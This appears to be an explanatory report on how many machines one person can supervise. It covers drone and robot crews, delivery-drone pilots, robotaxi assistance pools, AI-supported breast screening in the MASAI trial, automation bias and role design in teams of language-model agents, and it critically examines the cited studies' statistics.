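Running a mission was much harder than monitoring the machines' health. Ten operators each used three drones to guard a building with several entrances, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each four-minute scenario contained eight events. Seven operators gave up before the end, and the other three had only some success.

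Operators had managed two drones when both followed the same vehicle. They controlled one camera, and the other drone positioned itself to match. They kept the vehicle locked in view 42% of the time with two drones, compared with 31% with one. The second drone added another view of the same vehicle, whereas the three-drone mission required operators to handle several problems at once.

### One operator or a team

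Porat and colleagues next compared single operators with teams that had one person per drone. Everyone watched a building, reported vehicles entering and leaving, and tracked any that looked suspicious. Some single operators, but none of the teams, had software aids that could, for example, point a camera at a list of places in turn or make one drone follow another.

| Operators and drones | Missed vehicle exits | Missed vehicle entrances | Same vehicle reported more than once | Time to settle into the mission (minutes) |
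|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators, two drones | 2% | 3% | 15% | 10 |
| One operator, two drones | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6 |
| One operator with aids, two drones | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2 |
| Three operators, three drones | 1% | 1% | 25% | 13 |
| One operator with aids, three drones | 3% | 3% | 8% | 3.5 |

With two drones, adding a second person barely improved performance, and that person described the work as calm to the point of boredom. With three drones, the team missed fewer vehicles but reported a quarter of them more than once and took nearly four times as long to settle. The same problems slowed self-contained teams in the search-and-rescue experiments, where nobody could easily see what a colleague had already claimed.

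The aids account for some of the difference in settling time, since one person with two drones needed six minutes without them and two minutes with them. They don't seem to account for the repeated reports, which stayed at 5% either way. No single operator handled three drones without aids, and no team handled three with them, so a team with a good shared display might have missed few vehicles and also avoided the repetition.

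Just six operators took part in the two-drone test and eight in the three-drone test, and eight people can form only two separate teams of three. The paper reports that the three-person team was significantly better (p < 0.01), but that result probably relies on many observations of the same few people.

Neither single operators nor the team of four could handle four drones. The single operators felt lost, and some stopped looking at the fourth drone. The team talked constantly and sent so many repeated reports that the researchers couldn't make a useful comparison.

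Another test, using slow ground vehicles that patrolled a border fence, showed that the mix of tasks can matter more than the number of machines.

| Arrangement | Time to identify an obstacle | Missed obstacles | Time to identify a hazard on the fence | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one vehicle: one drives, one watches | 4 seconds | 3% | 3 seconds | 2% |
| One person drives and watches one vehicle | 7 seconds | 6% | 9 seconds | 5% |
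| One person watches the cameras of five vehicles | 5 seconds | 4% | 4.5 seconds | 3% |

One person watching five vehicles did better than one person both driving and watching a single vehicle. Somebody or something still had to drive the five, so this doesn't mean that one operator could run them all. It does suggest that a short-handed crew should consider dividing the work by function before giving each person a whole vehicle. The drawback was a delay whenever the watcher saw a hazard and had to tell the driver to stop. Only three people took part in the one-person tests, so the exact percentages mean little.

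Porat and colleagues concluded that one experienced operator could monitor the health of about 15 drones but run missions with no more than three. For practical use, they aimed for two drones per operator, with a third on demand. An operator with two drones can take a third from a colleague who is overloaded or whose drone has found something.

### A swarm with one commander

The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded trials in which one person directed far more machines than this. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from a final exercise in November 2021 at an Army training site built to resemble a town, where two trained commanders took shifts directing a swarm of small drones and ground robots.

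The commander wore a virtual reality headset and chose tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could select nearby robots with the right cameras or other equipment. The robots planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and could swap places when a battery ran low. Much of the mission followed a plan that the team had written and tested in simulation beforehand.

The researchers used sensors to estimate the commanders' workload continuously. Workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates were above it. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, these periods lasted a few minutes at a time, and the commanders still completed their missions. But a few minutes of overload may matter a lot if they coincide with an important decision, and the overall percentage doesn't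 show whether they did.

The fan-out was so high partly because the commander mostly dealt with groups. If 100 robots work as six groups, the commander has six things to supervise as long as each group can handle its own problems. The number of robots then matters less than how often a group needs help and whether its members fail separately or together. When a single robot gets stuck, the commander may still have to look at it individually.

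The ratio of one person to 100 robots also leaves out other people a swarm may need. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme, which divided its people into five roles: swarm commander, swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. The commander planned and adjusted the mission but did not directly command the swarm. An organisation that takes "one operator" to mean "one employee" could have nobody to prepare the vehicles or find out why one has stopped responding.

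The trials show that one commander can direct such a swarm through a prepared mission. They are weaker evidence about how well the commander did it, because members of the team that built the system ran the evaluation, which had only two participants.

### What the operator adds

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested whether robots that can do much by themselves still benefit from a supervisor. They ran 16 outdoor missions, lasting ten hours in total, in which robots searched for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins. An operator could direct the robots in some missions, and the robots searched alone in the others.

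The robots found more objects, covered more new ground and went longer between safety problems when they had an operator. Operators helped by sending robots to promising areas and guiding them through places where they were likely to have trouble. In routine conditions, the scores were similar with and without an operator. Like a second pilot, the operator seems to be most useful when something unusual happens.

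The robots with an operator found their first object sooner, but the team was slower to respond to information the robots sent back. This delay is the waiting time in the extended formula. The engineers had faced a related problem in an earlier DARPA competition, where an operator had to review every possible object the robots detected. The detection software had to allow many false alarms to avoid missing objects, and several robots could have sent more reports than one person could check. The engineers programmed each robot to track an object and filter its own reports before sending them, which reduced the number of interventions without requiring the operator to work faster.

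### Low workload and late responses

A delivery drone needs even less attention than a robot searching a cave. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied six pilots at the drone company Wing, using its delivery simulator. Each pilot supervised about 30 drones in the air for an hour, and later an average of about 76 and a maximum of 96. The pilots also dealt with crewed aircraft entering the area and a change in the weather.

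The operators' estimated workload never reached the overload range, and the number of drones did not significantly affect it overall. By their own ratings, they had too little to do. They spent most of their time watching a display of other air traffic, and their main decision was whether to pause deliveries.

The researchers had expected the number of drones to make little or no difference to the pilots' performance or workload. However, the model they used to predict workload assumed that it would rise with the number of drones, though less than proportionally, because people can scan many similar objects efficiently. The formula was

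w = a(1 + r ln n)

where w is workload, a is the workload from one drone, n is the number of drones, and r sets how quickly workload grows. They set r at 0.5, based on earlier projects. Going from 30 drones to 76 then raises this part of the workload from 2.70a to 3.17a, or about 17%, although the number of drones is two and a half times as large. Even this was too pessimistic. The full model, which included the unexpected events, predicted an average workload of 78 with the smaller fleet, well above the overload threshold of 60.

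Adams and colleagues say the results debunk the theory that pilots perform worse when they supervise more aircraft. That claim is too strong for a study of six pilots from one company, which collaborated on the research and would benefit from higher ratios of aircraft to pilots. All six also supervised the larger fleet after an hour's practice with the smaller one. The results do support the conclusion that the number of drones is a poor measure of the work when the pilot hardly ever has to deal with an individual drone.

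The pilots' response to the weather is more worrying. They knew roughly when to expect a weather update, and it reported conditions that required them to pause deliveries. In the session with about 30 drones, four of the six had apparently not paused when the researchers questioned them about two minutes later, and three still hadn't after more than five minutes. They did better with the larger fleet, probably because they had learned what to look for.

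The fan-out formula doesn't cover this kind of failure, because it is based on the limits of the operator's time, and these pilots had time to spare but were slow to notice a line of text. Each extra drone adds little work but increases the harm if the pilot misses an event that affects them all. Before raising the number of drones, it would make sense to have the software alert the pilot to a dangerous forecast or pause deliveries itself.

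### Sharing a pool of machines

Operators can also share a pool of machines, as some pairs did in the earlier experiment with search robots. NASA's working group on these operations calls this m:N control, with m operators for N aircraft. Sharing helps much more when there are more operators and each request is short.

Robotaxis fit this description well. A robotaxi drives itself most of the time and contacts a remote assistant when it can't decide what to do, for example when a delivery van is blocking the lane. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 cars together send 25 requests an hour at random times, and that the time to answer each one varies randomly around an average of two minutes.

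| Arrangement | Share of time each assistant is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant for 25 cars | 83% | 10 minutes |
| Ten assistants sharing 250 cars | 83% | 35 seconds |

Both arrangements have 25 cars per assistant, but in the large pool an assistant is usually free. The ratio of cars to assistants is therefore a poor guide to the quality of supervision unless the company also reports how often cars request help and how long they wait for it.

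The ratio also depends on which assistants and cars the company counts. Keeping ten assistants on duty around the clock takes about 50 employees, using the earlier estimate of five people per post. The same service could claim 25 cars per assistant on duty or five per assistant employed. Counting cars parked at a depot would raise either figure without adding to anyone's workload.

A pool works well only if the requests are mostly independent. A power cut that turned off a city's traffic lights might make 100 cars send requests at once. Ten assistants would need 20 minutes to clear the queue even if no other requests came in, and the stopped cars could block traffic in the meantime. The company might keep more assistants on call for such an event, but it would be better if the cars could handle a dark traffic light without help.

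When drone operators share aircraft, whoever takes over a drone also needs time to work out where it is, what its camera is pointing at and what the previous operator was trying to do. Porat and colleagues developed a display that shows operators which drone has the best view of their target, so they can switch without asking everyone else. A robotaxi assistant usually needs less background, because the question is about one street at one moment. Pools should therefore suit short, self-contained requests better than a long pursuit.

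### Software that reallocates the work

In a pool, somebody has to notice when one operator has too much to do. Some researchers want software to do this, using measurements of how the operators are coping. Mina, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks*, propose a method that scores each robot and its operator from 0 to 1 on three things: the robot's condition, the operator's condition and their recent performance. For one operator with one robot,

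score = lowest of the three × average of the three

and each robot's share of the work is its score divided by the total.

Suppose one robot scores 1.0 for its own condition, 0.5 for its stressed operator and 0.9 for performance, and another scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying each robot's lowest value by its average gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the first and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the second. The first robot therefore receives 0.40 / 1.12, or about 36% of the work, and the second receives 64%. If a robot fails or its operator collapses, one of its three values is zero, so it gets no work.

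The software moves towards the new shares gradually to avoid overwhelming anyone. If the stressed operator had half the work and the software moved halfway to the target at each step, that operator's next share would be 43%. Going slowly gives the colleague time to adjust but leaves the stressed operator overloaded for longer.

The method depends on measuring the operator's condition correctly. Mina and colleagues describe a heartbeat-based stress detector that was right 79.9% of the time on existing data. The software may also keep giving work to the most capable operator until that person is overloaded too. Operators who realise that looking stressed brings less work might exaggerate their stress.

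Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, tested a related system with 16 pairs of people, who watched camera feeds from moving robots and clicked on abnormal objects. They gained one point for each correct click and lost three for each mistake. The software changed how many feeds each person watched, based on participants' own ratings of their workload, predictions of it from body sensors and facial video, or both. In some sessions it needed the participants' approval before making a change. In two other sessions, the feeds were divided equally or as the pair had agreed beforehand, and the division stayed fixed.

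The table gives the average scores, scaled so that 1.00 is about average.

| Basis for dividing the feeds | Without consulting the pair | With consultation or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Workload ratings | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sensor predictions | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Ratings and sensor predictions | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Jo and colleagues conclude that consulting teammates works better than relying on the software alone, but their averages don't support this. Pairs who agreed on fixed shares beforehand scored 1.03, the same as when the software used both kinds of measurement without approval and slightly less than when it used only the sensors. Consultation did outperform the versions that relied on workload ratings.

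None of these differences is reliable. The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05, and the comparison of the four methods without consultation only just met it (p = 0.0995). The p values for individual pairs of methods don't appear to include the correction for multiple comparisons that the paper describes, and none would be significant with it. Agreed shares were also not significantly better than equal ones (p = 0.23).

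Most participants said they preferred a changing workload to a fixed one. Talking beforehand takes little effort and needs no sensors, so a small crew could reasonably start with that. The crew would still need a way to change how the work is divided once it had started, which a prior agreement doesn't provide.

Taking a few machines away from a struggling operator may not bring immediate relief. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms in which one drone vanished. After each clip, participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the swarm had already been at the smaller size. When it grew slightly, their ratings tended to be the same or lower. These effects disappeared when the size changed by eight drones or more,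 but sudden increases of eight made people less accurate.

The researchers suggest that effort persists after a small reduction, while a large change resets it. People may instead have based each rating partly on the one they had given a few seconds earlier, though that wouldn't easily explain why large changes had no such effect. The differences were modest, and watching a short clip is very different from running a mission. If the pattern holds in real work, a supervisor should add machines a few at a time but remove several at once when someone is overloaded.

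## Giving a crew member's role to an AI system

An organisation can give a crew member's role to a machine instead of giving one person more machines to supervise. Proposals to fly airliners with one pilot, for example, would give much of the second pilot's job to onboard systems. The machine has to perform the duties of the role, and the rest of the crew has to manage without anything else the human did.

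Good crew members do a lot that isn't on their list of duties, such as anticipating needs, volunteering information and noticing other people's errors. A loader sees the turret turning and reaches for the next round before the order comes. A flight engineer mentions the fuel without being asked, and a lookout who overhears the helmsman repeat the wrong heading corrects it. A designer who works only from the written duties could easily leave all of this out of the AI system's role.

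### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (2016), Cooke, Demir and McNeese describe what happened when a computer program replaced the pilot in the three-person drone crew. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the program, which had about 2,400 rules for simulating human thought and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It flew the simulated drone and exchanged typed messages with two people, the planner and the payload operator.

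The researchers calculated a coordination score for each photograph from the times when the planner sent information about the target (I), the pilot and payload operator negotiated the altitude and speed (N), and the payload operator gave feedback on the result (F).

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

If the information comes 60 seconds before the feedback and the negotiation comes 20 seconds before it, κ is 60/20 = 3. If the information comes only 10 seconds before the feedback, after the other two have negotiated without it, κ is 10/20 = 0.5.

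Teams that typed had lower coordination scores than teams that talked, but they did not perform significantly worse. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message, and shorter delays were associated with better performance. At that rate, a question and its answer involve 21 seconds of delay. Volunteered information involves half that delay and can arrive before anyone needs it.

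People seem to learn this with practice. In 20 human teams, members gave more updates on their own status as they flew more missions. Their questions about each other's status fell from 12.5 in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth, although that decline was not quite statistically significant.

The main experiment compared three kinds of pilot: the program, a novice, and an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. There were ten teams for each kind of pilot, and each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

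| Pilot | Average team score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Experimenter | 398 |
| Program | 293 |
| Novice | 249 |

The difference between the program's teams and the novices' teams was not significant. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the program's teams performed as well as the novices' teams over a whole mission but processed individual targets less efficiently. Members of the program's teams asked for information more than they offered it. The experimenter's teams did best, which suggests that a pilot can gain a lot by communicating at the right time, though the experimenter also flew better than the novices.

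The program was better at flying than at teamwork. In 120 test runs with simple software in the other two seats, it averaged 889 points on the pilot's individual score, compared with 767 for human pilots. With people in those seats, it scored lower than the novices. Testing such a program only with other software would have made it seem ready to replace a human pilot.

The team scores also make the program look better than it was. In four of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with its teammates even though they were communicating properly. The researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically. This is reasonable for studying how the program coordinates when it works, but a real crew would have had no pilot in 8% of its missions. The program also had trouble understanding ordinary typing, so the researchers gave its teammates a template for their messages. The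 template may have helped those teams by making their messages clearer, or it may have slowed them down.

### Working with a pilot believed to be a machine

People may also behave differently because they think a teammate is a machine. Cooke and colleagues tested this in the 20 human teams. They told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic and the other half that the pilot was a person working elsewhere. In fact, every pilot was a person in another room.

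*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported from early observations that people ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely. The full results don't show that they ignored it. Teams that believed their pilot was synthetic sent an average of 109 messages per mission, compared with 102 in the other teams, which was not a significant difference. They also made 696 suggestions to each other over the experiment, compared with 511. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a wish to control the automation, but the overall difference was not significant either.

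The planners and payload operators who thought the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly, and were more eager to work with it again, than those who did not. Teams in the two groups scored almost the same, so this preference did not reflect better results. A crew's satisfaction with a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how well it does the job.

The deception may not have worked well. When asked afterwards, 90% of these participants said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question may have prompted some of them to say so.

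### What language models could change

The synthetic pilot predates today's language models, which understand ordinary text much better. A pilot built on a language model would probably not need the template, and could explain its actions or answer questions its designers had not expected.

The AI system might still not volunteer information at the right time, because that requires keeping track of what its teammates know and what they will need next. Language models usually respond to prompts, so the designer also has to decide what should prompt one to speak, such as an approaching target or a change in the plan. If it speaks too rarely, teammates have to ask for information, and if it speaks too often, they have to read messages they don't need while flying a mission.

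The old testbed would be a good place to measure this. Researchers could give a language model the pilot's role, let its teammates write freely, and count how often it offers information before anyone asks. They could also have a teammate give it a wrong altitude and see whether it notices. They should compare it with expert pilots as well as novices, because matching a novice is a low standard for a post that an experienced person used to fill. Any mission in which the model stops responding should count as a failure.

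### Showing what a machine teammate is doing

Even if a machine doesn't report information unprompted, a display can show what it is doing. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a display that listed a team's tasks, their priority, who had each one and whether it was finished. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes a study in which 24 people used the display to defend a simulated base. Half had a human teammate and half an autonomous one, and they worked in various team structures. Each teammate directed a separate set of unmanned vehicles.

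Participants gave the display's overall look and feel an average of 4.38 out of 5. They all valued being able to look up a teammate's tasks, but disagreed about whether these should always be on the screen. They also wanted to see how much of each task was complete without opening it. The designers then gave each task a progress bar and put the operator's own tasks and shared tasks in separate columns. The operator could open more columns to see teammates' tasks when needed.

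These ratings cover only the display, so they don't show which team structure worked best or whether people with an autonomous teammate needed the display more. They suggest that a display could replace some of the conversation a crew loses when it loses a human colleague, much as the shared list of contacts reduced messages in the search-and-rescue experiments. But a display can show which change matters most only if somebody has programmed it to, and the operator still has to look at it.

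### Software in the coordinator's job

CoSTAR, a robotics team entered by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, had to replace a coordinator when the competition changed its staffing rules. Teams sent robots into tunnels and caves to look for objects, and only one person could control the robots. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of people allowed in the staging area, including the robot supervisor, fell from ten to five between two rounds. It takes at least two people to lift one robot, so the team could not easily spare anyone to coordinate the others.

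Previously, the crew's coordinator had read from paper checklists and told the supervisor what to do next. The team gave this job to software called Copilot. The first version was only a partial success. The supervisor no longer had to remember the tasks, but had to start many of them, carry out parts by hand and confirm that they were finished. The supervisor had therefore taken on some of the coordinator's work.

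The team automated more of the tasks in the next version. For four robots, the system had about 60 tasks to schedule during setup and deployment, and it revised the schedule every second or two. It checked that the conditions were right before each task and that the task had worked afterwards. If a task failed, the system tried again several times before reporting the problem to the supervisor. The supervisor still decided whether each robot should enter the course.

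In an earlier round without Copilot, the team took more than 5.5 minutes on average to send in each robot. In the first preliminary run of the final event, it sent in six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. At the earlier rate, sending in six robots would have taken more than half an hour.

The team's results can't be credited to Copilot alone, because the team had also replaced its control screens, and its robots and procedures had matured over another year of development. Testing Copilot with the old screens would help separate these effects. In the other two runs of the final event, the team met its target of one robot a minute only for the first three robots.

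The coordinator's job was easier to give to software than the drone pilot's because so much of it was already on a checklist. Copilot could predict the next task because someone had specified which steps had to come before it. It could detect that a sensor had failed to start, but a person still had to find the loose cable. A human coordinator standing beside the robot might have seen the cable before the sensor failed.

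### One radiologist instead of two

Breast screening gives much stronger evidence, from a trial with more than 100,000 women. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries don't have enough of them. In the trial, Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software took over part of the second radiologist's job.

The researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they looked at the marks only after reading the mammogram without them. The radiologists decided which women to recall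 for more tests.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported how the mammograms and cancers were distributed among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group. The software failed to score 306 mammograms, which were read in the usual way.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 mammograms |
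|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 92% of women had one reader, and the second readers concentrated on the small group that had 85% of the detected cancers.

The results for the whole trial come from two papers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

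| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers. The rate of false positives, in which a woman without cancer is recalled, was about the same in both groups. The researchers did not measure how long the readings took. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assumed, radiologists would have spent about 970 fewer hours reading in the AI group. Other staff would have had slightly more to do, because 83 more women needed further tests.

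The result for interval cancers is less certain. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed their test of being no worse. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that the screening reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. That may be true, but the trial did not establish a reduction (p = 0.41).

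The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest of the 76 might have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 were invasive, which makes it less likely that most were harmless. Later screening rounds should help to settle this.

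### Why the second reader was easier to replace

The second reader works much more independently than a drone pilot. The two radiologists don't have to exchange information while they read, so their work is close to what Thompson called pooled interdependence. The second reader mainly looks for what the first one missed, and the software marked suspicious areas for the same purpose. It replaced only some of the second readings, and the radiologists could still take a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

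The second reader also had a fairly small effect before AI was introduced. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The AI group found 1.4 more per 1,000 than the group with two radiologists. Since no group had a single radiologist without AI, the trial can't show how much of this came from the marks, the risk scores or the second reading of risky mammograms. MASAI also did not test using the software only to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

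According to ecancer, Gommers said the study did not support replacing healthcare professionals, because every mammogram still needed at least one radiologist. A clinic short of radiologists can still use the result to run the same screening programme with fewer of them, but it would need a plan for software failures. MASAI's AI group averaged 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 in the other group, so if the software failed, a clinic with only enough radiologists for AI-supported reading would suddenly have about 80% more readings to do.

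The clinic would also need experienced radiologists. Of the 16 in the trial, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. When two people read every mammogram, a newcomer can work alongside an expert on all of them. With AI triage, fewer than one in ten mammograms gets a second reader, and most of those are ones the software rated as suspicious. The clinic would need another way to give newcomers practice with ordinary mammograms, or it could run short of radiologists qualified to read alone in a few years.

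The trial covered one round of screening in one part of Sweden. A single centre read all the mammograms, using one type of mammography machine and one AI system. The researchers have not yet reported whether the programme saves money or lives. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions have already started introducing the method.

### Accepting the machine's mistakes

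A radiologist who reads alone with AI support has to notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is mistaken. In screening, it could lead a radiologist to recall a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot, or to miss a cancer because the software gave it a low score.

Lång and colleagues deliberately tried to use the software's influence on radiologists, whom they expected to be more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more suspicious of mammograms with high ones. This makes sense when the scores are right, because cancer is much more common at a score of 10. They concluded that harmful automation bias did not seem to be a problem, since the false-positive rate had not risen.

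But the false positive rate can show only whether radiologists were too ready to believe high scores. If they were too ready to believe low ones, they would miss cancers. Interval cancers did not clearly increase, which is reassuring, but a fairly strong bias could still be hidden in the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 90 of 100 cancers and radiologists find 90% of those, or 81. If they also find 70% of the ten it doesn't flag, the total is 88. If low scores reassure them so much that they find only 30% of those ten, the total is 84. With about 400 cancers in each group, as in MASAI, researchers would be more likely to miss this difference than to detect it.

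A woman with a low score can still be diagnosed with cancer before her next screening. Earlier studies that applied the same version of the software to old mammograms found that 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10 at the previous screening. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%. Many of those cancers were probably not visible yet, but to catch any that were, the radiologist would have had to disagree with the software.

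It is hard for a person to check software reliably when the software is nearly always right. Radiologists in MASAI found about one cancer for every 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. Twelve of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 cases a year, so someone who read only these low-risk mammograms might find about one cancer a year. Mackworth's observers had far more frequent signals and still began to miss more of them after half an hour.

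The order in which people see the advice may also matter. Joann Elmore, who co-leads another screening trial, PRISM, warned in a comment on Topol's newsletter that automation bias can alter judgement unpredictably, especially when the computer's advice comes first. MASAI's radiologists saw the marks only after their own first look, which gives some protection, but they had already seen the AI's score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI results, and high-risk cases went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This keeps the human and machine checks separate but doesn't reduce the number of readings.

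Experience probably helps people resist bad advice, because experts have stronger opinions of their own to compare it with. MASAI can't show how much it helps, because only one of its radiologists had two years' experience or less, and that person was not allowed to read alone. But experts may come to rely on the software more as they get used to it. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead to over-reliance.

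A clinic could check for this by occasionally adding old mammograms with known cancers and low scores to radiologists' normal work. It could compare how often new and experienced radiologists find the cancers, and repeat the test each year to see whether anyone is getting worse. The results would also help it decide when a newcomer is ready to read alone, rather than assuming everyone is ready after two years.

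## Roles in teams of AI agents

Software can also fill every role in a crew. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through software tools over many steps. Developers often have several agents work on one task, and tend to name them after human jobs, such as planner, programmer and reviewer. Such a name may change very little about what an agent does, though it makes the team look like a human crew.

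### How developers build a team

Each agent has a role prompt that describes its job, and tools and permissions that might let it search the web or edit a file. A message channel determines which of the other agents' work it can read, and an order of work determines when each agent acts. Roughly, the prompt sets the agent's duties, the channel supplies its information, and the permissions give it authority.

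*Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a team with a manager, a researcher and an analyst, all running on the same language model. The manager must delegate and may not solve the whole task itself. The researcher searches the web for evidence, and the analyst calculates and checks for consistency. The manager may call the researcher a second time only if the first search hit an access block, missed the exact fact or found conflicting sources.

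Agents also need to know what the others have done. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the full history if a conversation has fewer than ten turns, a summary if it is of medium length, and retrieved extracts if the agents work for a long time. Summaries and extracts save space, but a handover that relies on them can leave something out.

Developers mostly choose between three orders of work, or combine them:

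- Coordinator: one agent splits up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.
- Peers: the agents discuss the task and settle on an answer, for example by voting.
- Independent copies: the agents work separately, and software puts their outputs together at the end.

The software framework that connects the agents also adds computation. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compares frameworks on planning the same four-day trip, with the same model and the same four roles. When the developer fixed the order of work in advance, the team made four calls to the language model and sent it 138 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a planner agent delegated to the others as it went along, the team made seven calls and sent 2,677 tokens.

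### What a role prompt changes

Some roles are defined only by the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists eight common roles, of which the planner, reviewer and critic typically have no tools. If these agents also run on the same model and see the same history as their teammates, only their instructions differ.

Giving an AI agent only a job title seems to do little. Orogat and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, what it was did not improve its work, and that describing what it could do helped only if the description included a procedure to follow. Choosing the right model can matter much more than choosing the right role. In *Learning What to Retain* (2026), software picked a role and a model for each step of a task. Picking the role at random lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems by about 2 percentage points, while picking the model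 at random lowered it by 14.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without role prompts. A planner, an executor and a reviewer, all using the same model, worked on competition maths problems for up to six rounds. Answers that the reviewer approved went to an automatic evaluator, which had the correct solution and gave the team a hint if the answer was wrong. In the comparison team, all three agents had the same short prompt, which didn't divide the work, but the third agent still decided when to submit.

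Without role prompts, the agents largely stopped specialising, but their first submitted answers were no less accurate. The agents were also more likely to recover from a wrong first answer. This held in all five combinations of model and benchmark, including two that used science problems.

The difference seems to come from the reviewer's authority. The reviewer with a role prompt often withheld approval, so its team got less feedback. Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round. On 400 problems with one model, the team corrected 61.3% of its wrong first answers, up from 19.8%, and did about as well as the team without roles.

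These comparisons were exploratory, and they don't mean that reviewers should approve everything. The evaluator knew the right answer and a wrong submission did no harm, whereas a wrong payment or a faulty software update could do serious harm. The reviewer also had nothing to check the first answer against. A reviewer that can run a program's tests has a better basis for rejecting the program than one that can only reread the code.

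Restricting what agents can do makes them keep to their roles, but may not improve the result. Yang and colleagues also tried a message format that gave the planner nowhere to write a final answer. With this format, the team recovered from more of its mistakes, but it ran out of retries before finishing in 8% to 17% of runs, and its overall accuracy did not improve.

An agent may also fail to use a permission it has. In a test by Orogat and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini never used a tool that its prompt described as optional, and failed to produce a valid travel plan. It succeeded when the prompt named the tool as the way to get prices. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, used the tool with either prompt. Newer models may need less explicit instructions, but a developer still has to check that an agent uses the permissions its role gives it.

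### Why agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of agent teams at work. Human experts agreed closely on how to apply the list, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had a language model use it to classify failures in 1,642 records from seven frameworks.

| Category | Share of failures | Common examples |
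|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
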